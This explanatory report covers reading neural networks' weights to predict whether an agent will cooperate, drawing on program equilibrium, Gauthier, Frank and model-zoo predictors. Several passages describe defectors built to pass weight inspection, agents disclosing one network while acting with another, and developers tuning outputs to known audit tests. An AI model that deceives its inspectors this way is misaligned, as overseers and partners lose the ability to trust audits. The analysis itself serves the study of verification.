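# Predicting a neural agent's behavior from its weights as a basis for conditional cooperation

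## Background: weights, policies and cooperation that depends on inspection

Two agents that would both gain from cooperating often fail to do so, because each does better by defecting and neither can tell what the other will do. One proposed remedy is for each agent to inspect how the other makes decisions, and to cooperate only if it finds that the other will cooperate with it. An agent that follows this rule is called a conditional cooperator. Game theorists worked out this idea for computer programs short enough to read line by line. But many artificial agents today are neural networks, whose decisions come from thousands, millions or billions of numbers called weights. No single weight has a meaning that one could look up, so inspecting such an agent means predicting its behavior from its weights.

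### Networks as policies

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, then adds up the products and a constant. In a common design, the unit then replaces a negative result with zero, a step written relu(z) = max(0, z). The factors and constants are the network's weights. Once training has set them, the weights and the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect) determine the output for every input. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives the general formula h_i = relu(W_i h_{i−1} + b_i) for each hidden layer, where W_i holds the factors and b_i the constants, and omits the relu in the last layer. If the network has one output per action and the agent takes the action with the largest output, the network is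 a policy, a rule for choosing an action given what the agent has observed.

For example, suppose an agent observes only whether the agent it is about to deal with cooperated (x = 1) or defected (x = 0) in its most recent encounter with anyone. Two hidden units compute relu(x) and relu(1 − x), which become the outputs for "cooperate" and "defect" respectively. When x = 1, the outputs are 1 and 0, so the agent cooperates. When x = 0, they are 0 and 1, so it defects. The whole network has ten weights and biases, including those set to zero.

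Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, works with networks of 1,218 weights that play a repeated game and carry a memory from round to round. These networks are tiny compared with those in deployed systems.

### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of failed cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the payoffs: T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 it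 looks like this, the row player's payoff first:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the counterpart cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the counterpart defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the counterpart does. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

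Trusting the counterpart does not give a player a reason to cooperate. If a player believes the counterpart will cooperate with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, an advantage that grows with the player's trust.

This argument depends on the assumption that q stays the same whichever action the player takes, which is true in a one-shot game between strangers. But if the counterpart could see what kind of agent it was facing, and cooperated only with cooperators, the player would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating would be better.

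### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, made this precise with a game in which players submit programs that choose their actions. In his illustration, two programmers each submit a program that decides whether to open some private disk space to public use, and a computer then runs both programs. Tennenholtz relied on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A programmer can therefore submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect".

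If both players submit this program, the two texts match, both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the unchanged program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. Defection still dominates among actions, but it no longer dominates among programs, because changing one's program changes what the other program does.

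Tennenholtz also proved more generally that every achievable set of payoffs is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if its opponents were trying to minimize its payoff. In the game above, that minimum is 1. These equilibria include bad outcomes as well as good ones, so letting programs see each other makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds however much or little the programs can see of each other.

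Critch (2016) points out a more practical weakness of the identical-program test in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Adding a single comment to one copy of a program makes the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the test "fairly trivial" and the wider field open-source game theory. Later designs in that field replace the text comparison with a formal proof about the counterpart's program or, as in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), with a simulation of it.

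### Why comparing files fails for networks

Tennenholtz's argument does not require the program to be source code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that machine learning agents would disclose their weights instead. Two copies of the same downloaded model could use the identical-program test unchanged. The test fails for other pairs of models, and the ten-number network is enough to show why.

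| Network | Hidden factors | Hidden constants | Factors for "cooperate" | Factors for "defect" | Output constants | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Repeats the counterpart's last action |
| B | −4, 0.5 | 4, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.25, 0 | 0, 0 | Repeats the counterpart's last action |
| A with one constant changed | 1, −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | Always defects |

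Networks A and B differ in eight of their ten numbers but give exactly the same outputs. B has the two hidden units in the opposite order and on different scales. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes other changes that leave a network's function the same. The altered version of A differs from A in only one number, but it never cooperates. A test for identical files would reject B despite its identical behavior. A test that also accepted nearly identical files would be worse, because it would accept the altered version of A and still reject B.

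Networks that researchers actually use can also have different weights but the same policy. Crayton produced each policy in three ways, by compiling it into weights whose structure is easy to see, by shuffling, rescaling and padding those compiled weights, and by ordinary training. Before using any network, Crayton checked that it played as intended against every sequence of opponent moves up to a set length. Comparing the files alone would suggest that the three versions of a policy were unrelated agents.

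Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe the difficulty in terms of syntax, the way a program is written down, and semantics, the function it computes. A network's function is hard to infer from its weights because they are high-dimensional, unstructured and non-unique. Size is also a problem. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that if two networks take each other as input, at least one must process a network no smaller than itself, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs. In 2023 they knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to play under full mutual visibility.

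One alternative is to use source code instead of networks as the policies. Lin and colleagues have language models write policies as code and revise them in response to the opponent's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) also studies programs written by language models to read one another's code. These policies are readable, but this helps only if the agent's behavior comes from the code. If a network makes the decision, someone still has to predict what it will do.

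Predicting an opponent's behavior can help agents cooperate. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) gave two learning agents this prediction directly by making each one's decision process visible to the other, and combined this with learning rules that account for the opponent's learning. The agents reliably reached mutual cooperation in a single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They did much worse in the game of chicken, where each side wants the other to give way, and sometimes ended in the worst outcome for both.

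### Levels of access

How well anyone can predict a network's behavior depends on how much of the network they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out levels of access for outside auditors, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same scheme. The levels apply equally well to a counterpart deciding whether to cooperate.

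Black-box access lets an evaluator choose inputs and observe the outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. It is enough for network A, which has only two possible inputs and so needs only two queries. But an agent with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10^30 possible input combinations, too many to test. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods are therefore unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

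Grey-box access adds a limited view of the network's internals. The most useful part here is the activations, the intermediate values a network computes while it processes a particular input. For network A at x = 1, these are 1 and 0. Activations can reveal something about how a network reached its answer, but only for one input at a time, and someone has to choose that input.

White-box access means access to the full weights. It includes the other two levels, since anyone who holds the weights can run the network on any input and record everything it computes. It also allows reasoning about inputs that nobody has run. For example, one can derive from A's ten numbers that A cooperates exactly when x is greater than 0.5, without querying A. But anyone who holds the weights can also copy the agent or search for inputs that make it misbehave, so its owner may well hesitate to share them with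 a counterpart. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its parameters.

### Measuring a reader

Here, a reader is any method that uses a network's weights to predict its behavior or some property of it. The recognition rate, a, is the probability that a reader correctly identifies a conditional cooperator. The miss rate, m, is the probability that it mistakes a defector for a cooperator. Whoever relies on the reader loses good partners if a is low and gets the sucker payoff more often if m is high.

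Most readers produce a score, and the user decides where to draw the line. Imagine one that assigns a suspicion score to 100 conditional cooperators and 100 defectors:

| | Low suspicion | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators** | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| **Defectors** | 5 | 15 | 80 | 100 |

A user who cooperates only with low-suspicion networks gets a = 0.90 and m = 0.05. Accepting medium suspicion as well raises a to 0.98 and m to 0.20. Researchers often describe a reader without choosing a suspicion cutoff by reporting its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a random defector above a random cooperator. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table contains 10,000 pairs of one defector and one cooperator. The defector has the higher score in 9,190 pairs, and the scores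 tie in 730. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.9555, or about 0.96.

That AUROC is good, but five defectors sit in the lowest band, so anyone who relies on this reader and cooperates at all still accepts a miss rate of at least 0.05. The share of passing networks that are cooperators also depends on the mix of agents. With equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, 90 of the 95 networks that pass are cooperators. With ten defectors for every cooperator, the same reader passes 50 defectors for every 90 cooperators, so only 64% of the networks it passes are cooperators.

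### What the idea requires

A reading of an agent's weights has to be accurate enough to change which action is best for the agent relying on it, and a reading slightly below that accuracy may be useless. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight simple programs that received only partial information about one another. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. In one setting, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that their opponent merited it. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. These figures are specific to those eight programs and to payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for neural networks.

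Accuracy on ordinary networks is also not enough, because opponents are not drawn at random from a test collection. If five defectors in a hundred pass inspection, an opponent's designer has an incentive to build one of those five. Duclaux and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. They prove that the only outcomes of pure equilibria, those in which neither player picks its program at random, are then the equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Black-box testing is one of their examples, since an agent can change its behavior freely on any input outside the test set. Whether reading weights avoids this result depends on whether a designer can also hide a defection in the weights.

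Mutual inspection is also circular. If each agent cooperates exactly when it predicts that the other will, they could both cooperate or both defect and still follow the rule, and neither can finish its prediction before the other does. They need a decision rule that leads them both to cooperate and that neither can gain by abandoning.

Finally, each agent must act using the weights it discloses. This is guaranteed in Tennenholtz's setting, because a single computer compares the two files and then runs them. Two agents on separate servers have no such shared computer, so either agent could disclose one network and play with a different one.

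## How accurate a reading must be before cooperation pays

Philosophers and economists studied partly visible intentions in people long before anyone thought of reading network weights. People can often tell whether someone is trustworthy, but they sometimes get it wrong. The two classic treatments are David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and a 1987 article by the economist Robert Frank. Both argue that a cooperative disposition can benefit an agent, provided that others can recognize it well enough.

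### Gauthier's translucent agents

Gauthier starts with the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees no reason to keep an agreement when he would gain more by breaking it. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) explains that Gauthier answers the Foole by comparing two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer takes whatever action is best for it given what others do, so it defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with agents it believes to be constrained maximizers and defects against the rest.

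Whether a straightforward or a constrained maximizer does better depends on whether others can see its disposition. If they can't, the straightforward maximizer does better because it can defect against agents that cooperate with it. If dispositions are fully visible, no constrained maximizer will cooperate with it, and with the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) it always earns 1. A constrained maximizer also earns 1 against straightforward maximizers but earns 3 with its own kind, so it does better whenever the population contains others like it.

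Real people fall between these cases. Gauthier calls them translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". To find out when constraint pays for such agents, Gauthier rescales the payoffs so that T = 1 and S = 0, and uses three probabilities:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and so cooperate.
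- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer fails to recognize a straightforward maximizer that does recognize it, and so suffers exploitation.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Every agent can count on P, the payoff for mutual defection. A constrained maximizer adds R − P whenever it meets its own kind and the recognition is mutual, and loses P whenever a straightforward maximizer exploits it. A straightforward maximizer adds 1 − P whenever it exploits someone. The expected payoffs are therefore:

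Constrained: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)qP

Straightforward: P + rq(1 − P)

The first is larger exactly when

p/q > (1 − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)P / [r(R − P)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from defecting with the gain from cooperating. The second accounts for the losses from meeting straightforward maximizers, and it shrinks as r grows. On Gauthier's scale the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the condition reduces to p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). Mutual recognition therefore has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation even if the whole population is constrained, more than 2.5 times as likely if half is, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is.

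Some critics object that people's dispositions are not visible enough to others for constraint to benefit them. Gauthier replies, in a passage Esmaeili quotes, that people can develop the ability to detect sincerity. If someone who never developed it does not benefit from constraint, he argues, they were irrational to neglect the ability.

A more damaging objection concerns r, which Gauthier treats as fixed. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier has agents take account of each other's choices when they choose actions but treat each other's dispositions as given when they choose dispositions. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the reasoning fits only a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, and that two rational actors facing each other will both choose constraint only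 under very demanding assumptions. Mintoff considers a reply on Gauthier's behalf, that the "choice" of a disposition is only a device for asking which disposition is best to have, but thinks it doesn't help much because the answer still depends on holding everyone else's disposition fixed.

Defection dominates in a Prisoner's Dilemma by definition, so one might doubt that such cooperation makes sense at all. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that the payoffs can be read as what a player would prefer when deciding alone, with no other rational agent involved. On this reading, the payoffs do not determine what a rational player does in a game, and Gauthier's claim is at least coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more practical question of why anyone would expect a player to carry out a visible intention when ignoring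 it brings a higher payoff. It finds conditional strategies more convincing as designs for agents than as intentions that players form during a game. Neural networks fit the design version well because the weights that a reader examines also produce the action. As long as the displayed weights are the ones in use, there is no later moment at which the agent reconsiders.

### Frank's blushers

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, approaches the same problem through involuntary signals. A blush may embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank models which tastes would emerge because they help people bind themselves to a course of action that will later look unattractive, rather than taking tastes as given. These tastes are very different from the ones in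 conventional models of rational choice.

In these terms, a visible conscience benefits its owner when the partnerships it makes possible are worth more than the opportunities to cheat that it spoils. But if cheats could learn to blush at the right moments, partners could learn nothing from a blush, and honest people would have given up those opportunities for a signal that no longer worked. The natural reply is that people cannot control when they blush, so the signal is hard to fake.

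That reply does not apply easily to networks, because a designer can set every weight, so nothing in a network is involuntary in the way a blush is. Reading weights can serve the same purpose as the blush in Frank's argument only if it is hard to build a defector whose weights look like a cooperator's.

Later work makes the action visible instead of the disposition. In an example from *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), two firms each believe that their choice will leak to the other with some probability ε and that the other will punish a defection harshly, so neither defects. If the punishment is only that the other firm defects too, then with the payoffs above, defecting earns 5(1 − ε) + ε, which is less than 3 only if ε is above one half. Harsher punishments lower that threshold. *Translucent Players* (2016) extends the idea to larger groups, where each of the other players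 has an independent chance of detecting a deviation. In both models cooperation depends on what players believe about detection, so an agent that wrongly thinks it is unreadable will still defect.

### The break-even calculation

The figures from here on are this report's own calculations. They apply the recognition rate a and the miss rate m, defined earlier, to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each conditional cooperator reads its counterpart and cooperates only if its reader classifies the counterpart as a conditional cooperator. Defectors always defect. The calculation assumes that the two agents' readers make errors independently.

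Take a = 0.80 and m = 0.06, the operating point of a detector for hidden defection that comes up later. When two conditional cooperators meet, there are four possibilities:

| What happens | Probability | Payoff to the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each recognizes the other | a² = 0.64 | R = 3 |
| Only the first recognizes the other, and cooperates alone | a(1 − a) = 0.16 | S = 0 |
| Only the second recognizes the other, and cooperates alone | a(1 − a) = 0.16 | T = 5 |
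| Neither recognizes the other | (1 − a)² = 0.04 | P = 1 |

The average payoff is a²R + a(1 − a)(S + T) + (1 − a)²P, or 2.76. With perfect readers, each agent would have received 3, so missing a fifth of good partners lowers the average by only 0.24 in this case.

A defector that meets a conditional cooperator earns T = 5 if the reader misses it, which happens with probability m = 0.06, and P = 1 otherwise. Its average is therefore mT + (1 − m)P = 1.24. The conditional cooperator earns S = 0 if the reader misses the defector and P otherwise, so it averages mS + (1 − m)P = 0.94. Two defectors earn 1 each.

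Now let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and let agents meet at random. Conditional cooperators do better than defectors if

2.76r + 0.94(1 − r) > 1.24r + 1(1 − r).

This holds when r is above 0.06/1.58, or about 4%. Compared with defecting, a conditional cooperator loses 0.06 in each meeting with a defector and gains 1.52 in each meeting with its own kind, so one meeting with its own kind makes up for about 25 with defectors.

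The required share rises quickly as the miss rate goes up. With a held at 0.80:

| Miss rate m | Defector's payoff against a conditional cooperator | Share of conditional cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.6% |
| 0.06 | 1.24 | 4% |
| 0.20 | 1.80 | 17% |
| 0.30 | 2.20 | 35% |
| 0.40 | 2.60 | 71% |
| 0.44 | 2.76 | 100% |

Above 0.44, a defector earns more from conditional cooperators than they earn from each other, and conditional cooperation fails in any population.

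The same numbers bear on Franssen's objection. Instead of a population, imagine two designers who each choose what kind of agent to build, knowing that the other is making the same choice:

| | Other builds a conditional cooperator | Other builds a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Build a conditional cooperator** | 2.76, 2.76 | 0.94, 1.24 |
| **Build a defector** | 1.24, 0.94 | 1, 1 |

This is now a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a stag hunt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and everyone prefers the first. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that the other will build a conditional cooperator should build one too. So with these payoffs, and with only these two designs available, cooperation between rational designers need not require very demanding assumptions. But a designer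 who is sure that the other will build a defector should still build a defector.

### When a misreading is expensive

These results change if cooperating alone is disastrous. With S = −100 and everything else unchanged, two conditional cooperators average 1.92 − 16 + 0.80 + 0.04 = −13.24. Each still cooperates alone in 16% of encounters and loses 100 each time. The damage comes entirely from misreadings between two agents that are both willing to cooperate.

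The decline starts well before −100:

| Sucker payoff S | Two conditional cooperators | Conditional cooperator against a defector | Share of conditional cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.76 | 0.94 | 4% |
| −5 | 1.96 | 0.64 | 33% |
| −9 | 1.32 | 0.40 | 88% |
| −100 | −13.24 | −5.06 | Never pays |

With these error rates, the break-even point is S = −9.5. Below that, the reader cannot support conditional cooperation, however common conditional cooperators are. At S = −100, even a reader that never missed a defector would need a recognition rate above 97/99, or about 98%, for conditional cooperators to earn more from each other than from mutual defection.

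The figure of −13.24 describes agents that follow their readers mechanically. Gauthier's constrained maximizers, in Mintoff's formulation, cooperate only if they expect to do better than under mutual defection. Such an agent would notice that even a genuine partner has a 20% chance of misreading it. Cooperating would then earn 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 100, or −17.6 on average, so the agent would defect even with a genuine partner and get the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

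Making the reader stricter does not solve this either. The hypothetical reader introduced earlier had a = 0.90 and m = 0.05 at its strict cutoff, and a = 0.98 and m = 0.20 at its lenient one. With S = 0, conditional cooperation pays at either cutoff, provided conditional cooperators make up about 3% of the population at the strict one or 14% at the lenient one. With S = −100, two conditional cooperators using the strict cutoff earn −6.11 each, because they too often reject partners who have already decided to cooperate. With the lenient cutoff they earn 1.02 each, less than the 1.80 a defector earns against them. Responding to high stakes with a stricter cutoff may therefore hurt an agent's partners, and the agent itself when its partners do the same.

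The required accuracy depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the gain from cooperating, so multiplying every payoff by a thousand would not change it. Because this ratio differs between agreements, no single pair of error rates can serve as a standard for readers. A reader that is accurate enough for an agreement to share disk space may be useless for one in which a betrayed party loses everything.

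### Sharing the readings

Most of the harm at S = −100 comes from cases where only one agent's reading is wrong, and this harm is avoidable. Suppose both agents see both readings, each knows that the other has seen them, and they cooperate only if both readings are favorable. Two conditional cooperators then both cooperate with probability 0.64 and otherwise both defect, for an average payoff of 2.28. When S = 0, this is somewhat worse than the 2.76 they averaged when acting separately, because when only one cooperated, the other received 5. But the average stays at 2.28 when S falls to −100, since neither ever cooperates while the other defects.

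Gauthier's formula implicitly assumes that agents share their readings. According to Esmaeili, Gauthier set aside the case in which one constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward one and so exploits it by accident. Franssen later added this case to the model. With p = a² = 0.64 and q = m = 0.06, Gauthier's condition requires about 5% of the population to be constrained when S = 0, close to the 4% found above. When S = −100, it requires about 85%, whereas with separate readings no share is enough. The formula is therefore right for agents that share their readings, but badly misleading for agents that don't when a mistake causes a large loss.

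The 85% is still high because sharing readings doesn't stop defectors from passing inspection. Each defector that passes leaves the agent it betrays with a payoff 101 lower than under mutual defection. If the miss rate m fell from 0.06 to 0.001, the required share would drop to about 7%. When stakes are high, agents therefore need both shared readings, which stop good partners from hurting each other, and a very low miss rate.

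Errors can also coincide without any sharing. If two copies of the same network use the same reader on each other, they will probably both pass or both fail. With perfect correlation they average 2.6, whatever S is. Assuming independence is therefore too pessimistic for identical agents when stakes are high, though it may be reasonable for networks and readers built by different developers.

### Defectors built to pass

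The miss rate in these formulas must be the rate for the defectors that an agent will meet. The designers of those defectors have an incentive to build whatever kind the reader misses. If a designer finds a kind that the reader always misses, the miss rate becomes 1, the defector earns 5 every time, and the conditional cooperator earns S.

A designer who gets past the reader only half the time still earns 3 on average against conditional cooperators, more than the 2.76 they earn from each other. Raising the miss rate m from 0.06 to 0.50 is worth 1.76 per encounter, more than the whole gain from conditional cooperation, so designers have a strong incentive to try. A useful standard would therefore measure m on defectors built by people who know how the reader works and are trying to defeat it. An average over ordinary networks gives a lower bound on m at best.

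The recognition rate should be measured on cooperators designed to be recognized. Honest designers want the reader to recognize their agents and may be willing to change the design to make that easier, so a reader that does poorly on arbitrary cooperators could still do well on theirs.

### The cost of reading

Reading takes computation, and possibly expert time. *Translucent Players* describes game theorists' model of a game with espionage, in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's planned move before acting. The break-even calculation can likewise include a cost c for each reading. If defectors don't read, then with the original payoffs, conditional cooperation is worthwhile when r is above (0.06 + c)/1.58. A cost of 0.1 raises the required share from 4% to about 10%, and a cost of 0.5 raises it to about 35%. At a cost of 1.52, the required share reaches 100% and reading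 uses up the whole advantage.

Each reading lowers the reader's payoff by c, which also gives agents a reason to stop checking. Suppose one agent that cooperates with everybody and reads nobody joins a population made up entirely of conditional cooperators. If the others' readers accept it 80% of the time, it earns 2.4, while the conditional cooperators earn 2.76 − c. With no defectors to catch, the agent that doesn't read does better once c exceeds 0.36. If others copy it, the population can lose its protection, and defectors can then move in and earn 5 against each agent that has stopped reading.

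Unlike a person, a network with fixed weights needs to be read only once, and the result applies to every copy. If a reading lowers the reader's payoff by 0.5 but serves for a hundred encounters, the reduction is 0.005 per encounter, and the required share returns to about 4%. An agent that keeps learning between encounters may need to be read again, because an old reading may no longer describe it.

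## Predictors trained on collections of networks

The most direct way to build a reader is to train it on examples. Researchers train a collection of thousands of networks, called a model zoo, measure some property of each, and fit a second model to predict that property from the weights. Most zoos contain image classifiers, and the property is usually how well each one performs. Recognizing a conditional cooperator is harder because it requires predicting what a stranger's network will do in particular situations.

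### Training a reader on a model zoo

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, set out the procedure that later work has largely followed:

1. Train many networks. They trained about 120,000, all with the same small design of 4,970 weights, on four sets of images: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, and photographs of animals and vehicles. Each network had its own random combination of training settings.
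2. Label each network with the property of interest, in this case its accuracy on images it had not trained on.
3. Turn the weights into features. The simplest features are the raw weights. The alternative was seven summary statistics (the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles) for the factors and for the constants in each of the four layers, or 56 numbers in all.
4. Fit a predictor to about half of the labeled networks. The best one combined many small decision trees.
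5. Test it on the other half, and then on networks from another source.

The usual measure of success is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's mean squared error to the mean squared error of always guessing the average, so perfect prediction gives 1 and guessing the average gives 0. With the 56 statistics, R² was between 0.984 and 0.993, depending on the set of images. At 0.984, a typical error is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the accuracies. With the raw weights, R² was slightly lower, between 0.970 and 0.989.

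Part of this success came from the easy task of identifying the many networks in the zoo that had learned almost nothing and scored near chance. Among the photograph classifiers trained with either of two common algorithms, Unterthiner and colleagues could separate these failures from the rest perfectly using one number, the largest constant in the last layer. The training settings alone also gave an R² of 0.92 to 0.94. A high R² over such a collection therefore doesn't show that the predictor can tell two competent networks apart.

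The predictors did less well on networks from another source. Unterthiner and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a predictor ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. When they trained a predictor on networks for one set of images and tested it on networks for another, τ was 0.60 to 0.80, so it ordered 80 to 90% of pairs correctly. On 216 much larger networks, τ was 0.28 to 0.59, or 64 to 80% of pairs. The predicted accuracies were also further from the true ones. An agent deciding whether to cooperate has to accept or reject a single counterpart, and a cutoff chosen on one population may be wrong for another even if the predictor still ranks networks well.

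### Different weights, same function

Researchers call a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same a symmetry. Two symmetries are enough to turn network A from the background section, which repeats the counterpart's last action, into network B:

| | First hidden unit | Its factors for "cooperate" and "defect" | Second hidden unit | Its factors for "cooperate" and "defect" |
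|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | relu(x) | 1, 0 | relu(1 − x) | 0, 1 |
| **After swapping the units** | relu(1 − x) | 0, 1 | relu(x) | 1, 0 |
| **After rescaling (network B)** | relu(4 − 4x) | 0, 0.25 | relu(0.5x) | 2, 0 |

Swapping the units only changes the order in which the network adds up their contributions. Rescaling preserves the output because relu(cz) = c · relu(z) for any positive c, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 cancels out when its outgoing weights are divided by 4. In all three rows, the output for "cooperate" is relu(x) and the output for "defect" is relu(1 − x).

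A layer of 64 units has 64!, or about 10^89, possible orders, and each unit can also have any positive scale. A predictor that takes raw weights has to learn from examples that all these versions are the same network.

Summary statistics avoid part of this problem, since the mean or maximum of a layer doesn't depend on the order of its units. But they discard information that determines behavior. Swapping A's output factors, so that the first unit feeds "defect" and the second feeds "cooperate", makes the network defect after cooperation and cooperate after defection. All seven statistics stay the same in every layer, so a predictor that uses only these statistics can't distinguish the changed network from A.

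A better solution is to build the symmetry into the predictor. The predictor can treat each hidden unit as a single item, made up of its incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weights, apply the same calculation to every item, and add up the results. The sum is the same in any order, but each item keeps a unit's weights together, so the predictor can still distinguish A from its opposite. Han and colleagues describe later designs that extend this idea. Some treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges, and some also account for rescaling.

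*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) reports that these graph-based predictors tend to be slow and need a lot of memory. Atkinson instead trained an ordinary predictor on reordered copies of each network. Each of the zoo's 60,000 image classifiers recognized one of 1,000 kinds of object, and the predictor had to name that kind. With up to 400 reordered copies per network, its first guess was right 71% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right answer 86% of the time, up from 47%.

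The remaining approach is probing, in which the predictor feeds the network a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and bases its prediction on the outputs. Networks that compute the same function give the same outputs, so their symmetries don't affect the prediction. The predictor learns during training which probes are most informative.

### Learned representations and public models

Labeling networks takes a lot of work, because someone has to run each one to measure what it does. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, 2024) reduces the need for labels by first learning from unlabeled networks. One model compresses a network's weights into a short list of numbers, called a hyper-representation, and another tries to rebuild the weights from that list. Schürholt found that simple predictors can use the list to estimate a network's performance, how far its training has progressed and which settings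 produced it. He later extended the method to larger networks and new architectures.

A model can rebuild a network's weights accurately and still change its behavior, since one wrong constant was enough to turn network A into a defector. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) compares actions instead of weights. It trains a model to rebuild policies that act like the originals on a sample of states. In simulated control tasks, the model compressed policies by up to a factor of 100,000 and kept most of the range of behavior. This is encouraging for weight reading because it suggests that a vast number of weight settings produce a much smaller variety of behavior. But the measure averages over sampled states, so a rebuilt policy can score well and still lack a rare exception in the original's behavior.

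*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on large public models. Developers usually make a new model by further training, or fine-tuning, an existing one. Horwitz and colleagues call all the models that descend from one ancestor a Model Tree. To test whether shared ancestry affects prediction, they trained two populations of 500 image classifiers. Each classifier learned 25 of 50 classes, and the predictor had to identify which 25. The classifiers in the first population all started from the same briefly trained network, while those in the second each started from their own random weights. A simple linear predictor was right 84.4% of the time for the first population and 50.2% for the second, where chance is 50%.

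When Horwitz and colleagues added 1,050 networks from three other trees to the 350 from the target tree, accuracy on the target tree fell from 84.4% to 72.4%. They therefore train a separate predictor for each tree, using a method they call ProbeX. It multiplies the weight matrix of one hidden layer by a set of learned vectors and predicts from the results. ProbeX requires access to the weights, unlike methods that probe a whole network through its inputs and outputs.

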